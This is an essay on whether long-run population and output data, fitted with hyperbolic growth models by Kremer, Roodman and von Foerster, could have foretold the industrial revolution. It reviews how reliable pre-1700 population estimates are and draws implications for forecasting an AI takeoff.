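# Did pre-industrial growth data foretell the industrial revolution? A test case for forecasting AI takeoff

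## What would it mean for growth data to foretell the industrial revolution?

The industrial revolution was the change from hand production to machines, factories and coal power. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread over much of the world in the nineteenth. It coincided with the sharpest acceleration in the long-run record of economic growth. Some economists and forecasters think this was less of a break with the past than it looks, because growth had been speeding up for thousands of years. They think someone with good records and the right equation could have predicted it. Others find no such speeding up in the record before about 1700.

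Both camps accept the rough outline. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles estimates of world population going back a million years. Its table shows 4 million people in 10,000 BC, when nearly everyone lived by foraging, and 170 million in the year 1, after several thousand years of farming. Population then reached 425 million in 1500, 1.6 billion in 1900 and 5.3 billion in 1990. These periods are easiest to compare by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. The doubling time was roughly 200 years between 1500 and 1900, and roughly 50 years in the twentieth century. The acceleration has stopped since the 1960s. Growth has stayed fast by older standards but has been much steadier.

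Population and gross world product (GWP) are two measures of the size of the human economy. GWP is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, which starts in the year 1, also corrects for differences in living costs between countries. For the distant past, the two measures are nearly equivalent. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, starts its GWP series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by $400 per person a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence.

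Treating early output this way assumes a Malthusian economy, in which population growth absorbs any gain in output and keeps income per person near subsistence. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* (2019) gives the example of an island whose coconuts feed 100 people. If the islanders learn to grow twice as many coconuts, the island soon holds 200 people, each about as poor as before. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes the same regime, in which technology improves slowly, population rises in proportion, and output per person stays flat. There is some evidence for this account. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested whether better land and technology made societies richer or only more crowded, and found no significant effect on income per person for periods up to 1500 CE.

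HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* reports the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of average world income, which was about $800 a year in the year 1, still about $800 a thousand years later, and roughly $1,140 in 1800. Over those eighteen centuries, population doubled about 2.4 times by Kremer's estimates, while income rose by only about half a doubling. Anyone who searches early GWP for signs of the industrial revolution is therefore mostly looking at population estimates, and how reliable those are is a separate dispute.

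### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, though people often use the term for any fast growth. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, however large it becomes. After 350 years it is about a thousand times its original size and still growing at 2%.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Doubling the economy's size multiplies its growth rate by two to the power B, where B is called the scale exponent. If B is 0, size has no effect on the growth rate and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

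Slate Star Codex works this through for an imaginary world of 100 million people in the year 1, whose population takes 1,000 years to double. The next doubling takes 500 years, then 250, then 125. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into 2,000 years and the curve reaches infinity at about the year 2000. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Any B above 0 leads to one, though a smaller B takes longer. The technical paper behind Roodman's study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

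The toy example does surprisingly well against Kremer's estimates, given that its two starting numbers are round ones picked for illustration:

| Year | Halving example (millions) | Estimated world population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 170 |
| 1000 | 200 | 265 |
| 1500 | 400 | 425 |
| 1750 | 800 | 720 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 1,325 |
| 1940 | 3,300 | 2,213 |
| 1990 | 20,000 | 5,333 |

This curve appears to fit the data well up to 1875. By 1990 it is almost four times too high, and by 2000 it has no finite value.

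### That growth would speed up, when, and by how much

"Foretelling the industrial revolution" could mean several things, and a method might succeed at one and fail at the others. The weakest is predicting that growth would eventually speed up. A hyperbolic curve implies this at every date, so a forecaster who believed in one would have made the same prediction in 500 BC and in 1500. The prediction still has some value. Roodman remarks in his technical paper that people hardly foresaw the great accelerations of the past, and a believer in constant growth would have denied that one was coming.

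Saying *when* is much harder, and it isn't clear at first what the question means. No point on a hyperbola marks the start of the revolution, so getting a date from the curve requires choosing a threshold, such as the doubling time falling below 100 years. In the halving example, that happens in 1800, 200 years before the curve reaches infinity.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose essay *Hyperbolic growth* has shaped much of this debate, thinks that even someone alive in 10,000 BC could have estimated the timing. Such a person could notice that the world economy was doubling every 4,000 years and guess that the great change was "a few doublings from now". But the guess depends heavily on B. If the first doubling takes 4,000 years and B is 1, the curve reaches infinity 8,000 years later, around 2000 BC. If B is 0.55, it gets there around 2600 CE. A forecaster in 10,000 BC had no earlier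 data to show which value was right. How much error is acceptable also depends on when the forecast is made. Missing by 500 years is an excellent result from 10,000 BC, an error of about 4%, but it would make a forecast from 1700 useless.

Chance widens the range further. Roodman's main tool is a stochastic growth model, a growth equation with random shocks, which produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. He fitted it to the whole record and then ran it forward many times from 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, growth is almost certain to explode eventually (the probability that it never does is about 1 in 100 million), but the date varies by thousands of years. In a sample of twenty runs, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

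Predicting that growth would speed up is different from predicting by how much. The doubling times that Christiano lists for world output imply growth of about 0.35% a year for the doubling that ended in 1765, about 1.7% for the one that ended in 1900, and about 4.6% for the one that ended in 1975. Someone in 1700 who expected growth to rise to 0.5% would have been right about the direction but missed most of the acceleration. Total output can also hide a change in what the growth consists of. Slate Star Codex suggests that the industrial revolution left total output roughly on the path it was already following, but that growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. A forecaster could have predicted the world output of 1900 exactly and still expected it to come from several billion peasants rather than a smaller, richer population.

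### A good fit and a back-test

It is easy to fit a curve to a history whose ending is known. Roodman explains why in a comment on Garfinkel's essay about this debate. If a modeller treats population as a curve plus an error, but doesn't specify how the errors behave, then any curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs any difference between the curve and the data. If the modeller specifies a probability distribution for the errors, they can calculate how probable the data are under each model, and some models do worse than others.

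A back-test is stricter because the modeller fits the model only to data before some date, then checks its forecast against what followed. Roodman did both, and the results differ. When he fitted his model to all the data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, actual GWP ran mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a very good fit. When he fitted it only to data through 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's projections, meaning that only about one simulated history in twenty had grown that large by then. The overall fit did not reveal this because nineteenth-century data had helped set the model's parameters.

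The most famous hyperbolic fit dates from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. With tongue in cheek, they predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past data well, but its forecast held for less than a decade. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had fallen by half when he wrote.

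People often repeat a claim from Slate Star Codex that an Egyptian, Roman or medieval economist with modern methods would have extrapolated to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Supporting that claim requires a back-test, but the essay offers only a straight-looking line through the whole series. Even a proper back-test somewhat overstates how well a past forecaster could have done. Nobody in 1700 had these population estimates, which modern scholars reconstructed, and nobody had a reason to pick this equation over others, since its appeal comes partly from the acceleration it is supposed to predict.

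### When a trend counts as a warning

Suppose that growth really did quicken at some point before 1700. Whether that was a warning depends on how often growth quickens when nothing follows. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{a transition is coming})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{no transition is coming})}$$

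An observer updates by multiplying their starting odds by this ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clear acceleration in growth appears in 60% of the histories where an industrial revolution follows within three centuries, and in 40% of those where none does. The ratio is then 1.5, and an observer who started at odds of 1 to 20 moves only from about 5% to about 7%. If the same acceleration appeared in only 3% of the histories without a revolution, the ratio would be 20 and the observer would reach even odds.

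Kremer's table appears to contain a false alarm, if its figures are reliable that far back. Population grew by 0.03% a year between 5000 and 4000 BC and by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, so an observer in 200 BC could have plotted a rising growth rate. The rate then fell by more than half, and between 200 and 400 CE it was zero. It did not pass its old peak until the eleventh century, and in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, during the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, growth stopped again and was briefly negative. Temporary spurts like these make the denominator of the ratio large.

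The numerator of the ratio depends on the kind of transition. If the industrial revolution was the steep part of a single hyperbolic curve, growth should have sped up more mildly in earlier centuries, and finding that speed-up would be some evidence that the revolution was coming. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. A one-off change need not affect earlier growth rates. In that case, flat growth is about as probable just before the change as it is when no change is coming, so the ratio is close to 1, and an observer in 1700 could have learned little from either a trend or the absence of one.

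AI forecasters care about this case because they must judge, before the event, whether growth data foretell an acceleration. World output has grown at a fairly steady few percent a year for decades. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* points out that strong reasons to expect about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and with it the arrival this century of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. Others, including Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, read the long record as a reason to expect another acceleration, though that piece calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the hyperbolic equation in which software quality replaces population. The pre-industrial record affects how much we can infer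 from today's figures about an AI takeoff, the period in which AI moves from modest to very large effects on the pace of research and economic growth. Steady growth now would be some evidence that no takeoff is near if output had visibly accelerated for centuries before the factories, but it is weak evidence either way if the industrial revolution came with little sign in the output totals.

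## Why would growth speed up as the economy gets bigger?

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply fast at first, then compete for food until their numbers level off. A hyperbolic curve requires the opposite, with each extra person making the whole population grow faster. The usual explanation is that people have ideas that others can copy. This effect can be small and still send the curve to infinity, which helps in judging the explanation.

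### From the growth equation to infinity

Let y be the size of the economy (population or GWP), and let s be a constant that sets the overall pace. In the hyperbolic model, the growth rate is s times y to the power B:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here dy/dt is the amount that the economy adds each year, and dividing by y turns it into a percentage rate. To solve the equation, collect everything that involves y on one side:

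$$y^{-(1+B)}\,dy = s\,dt$$

Integrating both sides, from a starting size y₀ at time 0, gives

$$y(t) = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

The quantity in brackets starts above zero and falls by the same amount, sB, every year. Since y is one divided by a power of that quantity, y becomes infinite when the quantity reaches zero. That happens after

$$t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB}\ \text{years}$$

The starting growth rate, g₀, is s times y₀ to the power B, so the time to infinity simplifies to 1/(B × g₀). An economy that starts out growing at 1% a year with a B of 1 would reach infinity in 100 years. Any positive B, however small, gives a finite time and so leads to a singularity. If B is 0, there is no singularity, and if B is negative, growth slows as the economy expands.

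The table shows four economies that all start at size 1 and grow at 1% a year to begin with.

| B | Years to infinity | Size after 50 years | Size after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.65 | 2.46 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.55 | 182 | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

After fifty years the four economies are still close together, and it would take very good data to tell them apart. With a B of 0.1, the curve is almost exponential for the first century, although it also reaches infinity eventually. Most of the difference between the curves appears late, so B is hard to estimate early.

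### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that although flies and bacteria compete as they multiply, creatures that can communicate can form coalitions. A large enough coalition amounts to a single player in a game against nature, and it may play better as it grows. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population, as in the equation above.

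They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out the ones that seemed to copy each other, and fitted the curve by least squares. With t as the calendar year, the result was

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

The exponent 0.990 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01 and the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, and they gave it a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone did this kind of fit in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that they chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two numbers around it.

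The next table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's. DeLong (1998) puts world population at 6 billion in the late 1990s, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives 15 November 2022 as the date it reached 8 billion.

| Year | Fitted curve (millions) | Actual population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 580 | 610 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,020 |
| 1980 | 3,970 | 4,450 |
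| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,330 |
| 2000 | 6,880 | about 6,000 |
| 2020 | 26,600 | under 8,000 |
| July 2026 | about 480,000 | 8,300 |

For thirty years after publication, the population was unexpectedly larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall below its predictions only around 1993.

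But the level of population was a poor test of the curve, because the forecast had gone wrong on the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s. To keep pace with the curve during the 1980s, population had to grow by about 2.4% a year, but on Kremer's figures it grew by 1.8%. It was still above the curve in 1987 only because it had started the decade 12% above it. Comparing growth rates would have shown years earlier that the forecast was failing.

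The date has passed. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year. The fitted formula predicted growth of nearly 270% a year by then. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The curve could not have predicted the slowdown, because its growth rate can only rise with population for any s and B above 0. The errors around 1960 didn't point to a slowdown either. Population was 8% above the curve and growing at about 2% a year, compared with 1.5% under the formula, so a careful observer would probably have moved the date earlier. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who dates the peak in growth to the early 1960s, says in the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* that von Foerster's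 picture was right just as it was about to become wrong.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought they were extrapolating cautiously, since the forecast went only 4% beyond two thousand years of data. But the extrapolation was far from cautious when measured in doublings rather than years. Population doubled about four times between the year 1 and 1960, and the forecast had it doubling infinitely many times in the next 67 years. The economist Javier Birchenall makes a related criticism in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, saying that the mathematics was fine but the forecast mistakenly treated a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

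They also wrote that, with their equation and the population evidence of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not print the calculations, and the claim looks fragile. A crude check is to set B to 1 and draw the curve through Kremer's population figures for the year 1 and for each ruler's time. The curve then reaches infinity around 3500 for Charlemagne (using the figure for 800), 2325 for Elizabeth (1600) and 2220 for Napoleon (1800). The dates do get closer to the present, but the errors are about 1,500, 300 and 190 years. Most of the gap between these results and the published ones presumably comes from disagreement about the population in the year 1, which is 95 million on their curve and 170 million in Kremer's table.

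### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered an explanation based on coalitions, but it included no economics. Kremer proposed an economic explanation in 1993, which most later writers use. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Inventing a better plough takes the same work whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

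More inventions mean more food, and in a Malthusian economy more food means more people, who invent more in turn. Turning this loop into the hyperbolic equation takes only a few lines. Let p be population and A the level of technology, and treat the amount of land as fixed. Output is

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer uses an α of about two-thirds in his examples. Output per person is then A times p to the power α − 1, which falls as people crowd the land.

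The Malthusian assumption holds income per person at a fixed subsistence level, ȳ. Setting output per person equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With α at two-thirds, the exponent is 3. A 1% improvement in technology lets population grow by about 3% before income falls back to where it started. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

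The last ingredient is invention. If each person contributes research productivity g, technology grows at the rate g × p. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. It depends heavily on income per person staying fixed. If better technology had made people richer instead, there would be no reason to expect the population growth rate to rise in step with population.

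A common objection is that ideas get harder to find, because inventors use up the easy ones first. Kremer allows for this with a more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones. It has one exponent, φ, for how existing technology affects the finding of new technology, and another, ψ, for how research output rises with the number of people. The scale exponent becomes

$$B = \psi - (1-\alpha)(1-\phi)$$

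In the simple model, φ and ψ are both 1. If φ drops to 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, but B falls only to about two-thirds, so ideas have to get much harder to find before the acceleration goes away. Roodman reports that Bloom and colleagues' estimates for American research since 1930 imply a φ of about −2.1. If ψ is 1, B would then be roughly zero if land's share of output is a third, and about 0.7 if it is a tenth. Those estimates describe modern research, and it is hard to say what the right φ would be for medieval farmers.

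Another possibility is that technology leads to more technology regardless of population. Kremer shows that this could produce the same long-run population curve if φ were about 4. But doubling the level of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight, and he notes that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without such a jump in growth. The data would still fit if φ was 4 for most of history and then dropped, though he finds that less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

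Kremer built on a 1988 model by Ronald Lee that also linked population to technology. Lee used the economist Ester Boserup's idea that people adopt new methods when the population grows too large for the old ones. Kremer objects that, if that were so, invention should have slowed as people became better off, but income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history.

Roodman explains that growth rates in Lee's model depend on the logarithms of population and technology, while Kremer's model uses powers. In a one-variable version of Lee's model, each doubling of size adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If growth rises from 1% to 2% to 3% to 4% over successive doublings, the doubling times shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. That series has no finite sum, so growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite on any date. More people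 can therefore mean faster growth without a singularity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the exact mathematical relationship between size and growth rate, which the story about ideas and food does not specify.

Kremer did not expect growth to reach infinity either. Populations can only grow so fast, and in the full version of his model technology eventually grows faster than population, so income rises and people have fewer children. That fits the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s, but he already knew about the slowdown when he added this part of the model.

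### What the population record gives for B

To test the model, Kremer compared the population at the start of each interval in his table with the population growth rate over that interval. Each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population.

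Kremer then let the exponent, B, vary. On data up to 1960, with longer intervals weighted more heavily, he estimates B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. This is about two standard errors above 1, the value at which the growth rate is proportional to population. Without the weights, the same data give 0.91. Adding the years after 1960 gives 1.03 with weights and 1.43 without. Kremer advises caution with these estimates because quite different exponents fit almost equally well. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, had also found that the yearly increase in population depends on the square of population, which is equivalent to a B of 1.

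All these numbers are well above zero. Kremer's figures also show how much of the pattern existed before the industrial revolution. He calculates that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. By his figures, average population was about thirteen times as large in the second period as in the first, so under his equation proportional growth should have been about thirteen times as fast, but it only doubled. Taken by themselves, the two averages imply a B of roughly a quarter.

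A mismatch like this barely affects the regression's fit, because errors are measured in percentage points and every growth rate in the table before 1500 is below 0.2% a year. The curve can be several times too high or too low in antiquity and still appear to fit very well if it follows the large modern rates. One of Kremer's tests suggests that population before 200 BC grew faster than its size would predict, and he offers the settlement of new land as a possible reason.

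He also tested for a break at 1800. He found none over the full sample, but could find one when he ended the data at 1960, before the slowdown. He thinks it plausible that research became more productive around 1800, for social reasons or because a cluster of related inventions arrived together. If something besides population did raise the pace of invention around then, even good population data would not have been enough to predict all of the growth that followed.

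Roodman objects that Kremer's regression treats the error in each interval as a separate addition. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and so changes its growth in every later period. Ignoring this probably makes extreme histories look rarer than they should. Roodman built his random version of the model largely to fix this problem.

### Regions that the sea cut off

World totals are limited as evidence because they cover a single case. Population, technology and many other things rose together, so it is hard to tell from a regression which drove which. Kremer's second test gets around this by comparing places that developed separately.

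When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and population density. The larger regions therefore had more people, and if people produce ideas, their technology should have advanced faster.

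By 1500, shortly after Columbus renewed contact, the regions' technology ranked as predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24, and all five 1 time in 120.

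He also ran his equation for each region, choosing its constant so that the Old World came out right.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is roughly right that Australia and Tasmania would stay almost as empty as they began, but its prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. It also requires people to be about six times as inventive as the world-population regression implies. Kremer admits both problems. Starting with a larger world population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises his prediction for the Americas to about 0.2, which is closer to the actual figure. Because the model needs adjustments like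 these, the numerical match is weak evidence, and the argument has to rely mostly on the ranking.

The ranking has problems too. Five cases is very few, and the odds of 1 in 24 apply only if nothing else connects land area with technology, when other things probably do. A bigger landmass has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals, so its people have more chances to start farming even if their numbers have no effect on how often they invent. Land quality also differs. More than half of Australia is desert, which is one reason its population density was no higher than Tasmania's.

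Tasmania poses another puzzle for the equation, because its people once made bone tools and then lost the skill. In Kremer's simple model, technology can only improve, at a rate that depends on population. He suggests that adding forgetting would allow small societies to stagnate or die out, and doubts that this matters for the world as a whole. But the whole world was once thinly settled too. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited progress over tens of thousands of years, and many foraging societies that kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world. That looks more like a barrier that only some regions got over than like slow, steady compounding. The gap between the Old World and Australia might then mostly reflect which of them had taken up farming.

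Even if population explains the ranking, we can't infer B from it. The regions would rank in the same order if B were 1 or a quarter, or under Lee's equation, which has no singularity. The islands are decent evidence that larger populations invented more before 1500, but we can't determine from them whether the effect was strong enough to bring an industrial revolution by 1800 rather than a thousand years later.

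## How much is known about output and population before 1700?

Most of the early population figures in this debate come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. Kremer took his world totals for 10,000 BC to 1900 largely from the atlas, and Roodman uses the same totals. Maddison relied on it for most of the world before 1500. McEvedy and Jones were open about how rough their numbers were, and joked that they had occasionally "just pulled the figures out of the sky".

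### Where the population figures come from

A few ancient states, including China and Rome, held censuses, as Roodman mentions. Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century and became common in the nineteenth. For most other places and times, McEvedy and Jones had to guess. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, reconstructs how they did it. (The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Economic History*.)

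Sometimes they started from the earliest census and worked backwards. This can give good results where counts of births and deaths survive, as in England, but few countries have them. Elsewhere they gave a country the growth rate of one they thought similar. In the atlas, Afghanistan has half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. For dates before 1500, they often guessed how many people a place could feed, based on the kind of economy they believed it had. Many of the results are suspiciously round. Of the 82 countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, 35% exactly doubled in population.

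McEvedy and Jones's atlas is unreliable even for England, one of the best-documented countries. It has the population of England and Wales growing by 0.32% a year from 1600 to 1650 and by 0.26% a year from 1650 to 1700. The historians Wrigley and Schofield, who worked back from the 1841 census using births and deaths, found growth of 0.5% a year in the first period and a slight decline in the second. The atlas thus smooths away a boom and a half-century of stagnation just before the industrial revolution. For 1700 to 1750, it gives growth of 0.10% a year, while Wrigley and Schofield found 0.26%.

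McEvedy and Jones also adjusted figures to fit a curve, including their total for the year 1. They defended that total, which is about 100 million below their total for 1000, by saying it better matched the "exponentially rising curve" that, in their view, everyone accepted as the best description of population growth. The demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr call this a dangerous circularity. Whether growth appears to have sped up before 1500 depends heavily on the total for the year 1, so a test that uses it partly tests what McEvedy and Jones thought the curve should look like.

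Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but Roodman points out that this is because authors copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that the totals are accurate. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, traces the borrowing through six population datasets. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier, and Kremer, Maddison and later compilers relied on McEvedy and Jones. Biraben, who produced a rival series, said that he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. Another demographer, Durand, graded Colin Clark's 1967 estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, which meant that they came from assumed growth rates instead of data. Newberry could not find out where the United Nations got its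 pre-1950 figures.

By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For example, he doubled Peru's population in 1000 and raised the figure for the future United States in 1500 by 125%. But he preferred the atlas to older sources on Africa because it assumed more dynamic growth there, an assumption for which neither he nor McEvedy and Jones offered independent evidence.

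Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who compare countries, and some of his complaints matter less for world totals. For example, the atlas rounds populations above 100 million to the nearest 5 million, which is trivial when the total is 425 million. Independent errors in individual countries would also partly cancel in a world total, but McEvedy and Jones copied growth rates between countries and adjusted totals towards a curve, so many of the errors probably run in the same direction and don't cancel.

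Guinnane argues that nobody knows the right population figure for most countries before 1500, so researchers have no correct series to switch to. The Long Now Foundation sums up his argument as the claim that the data are wrong. The usual defence of McEvedy and Jones's atlas is that nothing better covers the whole world. Guinnane quotes a version of this defence from Ashraf and Galor, whose study supports the Malthusian account of early economies and needs population figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For many of the countries in their study, the atlas gives only a share of a regional total. When Guinnane dropped those countries, the study's main result stayed statistically significant but changed greatly in size. The study may also be partly circular. If McEvedy and Jones gave places with good farming large populations because they assumed that good farming feeds more people, the finding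 that technology made societies more crowded partly reflects that assumption.

The figures for before 10,000 BC are rougher still. Kremer took his from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 proposed 125,000 people in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Deevey got the figure for 300,000 BC by multiplying 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land by 0.012 people per square kilometre. According to Newberry, McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for this period partly on the population density of modern gorillas. The economist Robin Hanson's model of long-run growth, Hanson (2000), uses newer numbers than Deevey's, but Roodman doubts that they are better. One relies on genetic evidence of a population bottleneck, which helps estimate how many people were our ancestors but not how many were alive. Another comes from a paper that printed a population of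 500,000, although multiplying its figures for area and density gives 9.65 million. These problems affect any model fitted to a million years of data, but not estimates of growth between the year 1 and 1700.

### Income per person and interpolation

An output series also needs estimates of income per person. Maddison's world averages are $467 for the year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500, with nothing in between. (These are in 1990 prices, so they are lower than the $800 given earlier.)

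DeLong wanted a series that went back a million years, so he estimated income from population growth. In a Malthusian economy, richer people should raise more children, so fast population growth is a sign of high income. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates for earlier periods.

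Roodman objects that DeLong took the relationship from a time when economies were escaping Malthusian conditions and applied it to a time when those conditions held. The method also derives early income entirely from early population, so it adds no independent information about output. Its results disagree with Maddison's later figures. DeLong has average income rising from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000, then only to $512 by 1500, while Maddison has it falling slightly in the first thousand years and rising by a quarter in the next five hundred.

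DeLong also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better products that ordinary statistics miss. This raises growth after 1800 by about 0.7 percentage points a year and leaves earlier growth unchanged. Roodman points out that products also improved between 800 and 1800. Adjusting only the later period builds a sharper industrial revolution into the data.

Roodman built his own output series from Maddison's averages and a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BC. For the dates in between, he assumed that the logarithm of income rose and fell in proportion to the logarithm of population. This is reasonable over thousands of years, but it goes wrong around the Black Death. His series has world income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, whereas historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague.

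Interpolation can also make a series look much better supported than it is. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate modellers use, gives population estimates for the whole world at regular dates. Newberry considers it slightly better than the atlas, mainly because its recent figures are more reliable, but the two are otherwise nearly identical. Roodman thinks HYDE's makers mostly interpolated other people's estimates, so he leaves its population figures out of his model.

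Suppose someone has population estimates of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 170 million for the year 1, and fills in a figure for every century between. If they assume a constant growth rate, they add 99 points that lie exactly on an exponential curve. If they draw a straight line instead, population grows by more than 40% in the first century and by about 1% in the last, so the growth rate appears to fall throughout the period. Neither method adds information about those centuries, but a regression would count the new points as 99 more observations.

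### Garfinkel's review and the radiocarbon record

In his review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel considers how well anyone can estimate growth before modern times. He examined the population series that Kremer used, a series for China, and several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's table contains an apparent false alarm, in which population growth sped up until 200 BC and then collapsed. The speed-up may never have happened, because most of the figures behind it come from that paragraph.

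Radiocarbon dates provide evidence that doesn't depend on the same guesses. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, then count how many belong to each period. Larger populations should leave more remains, so a rise in the count, after correcting for older material that has been lost, suggests that the population grew.

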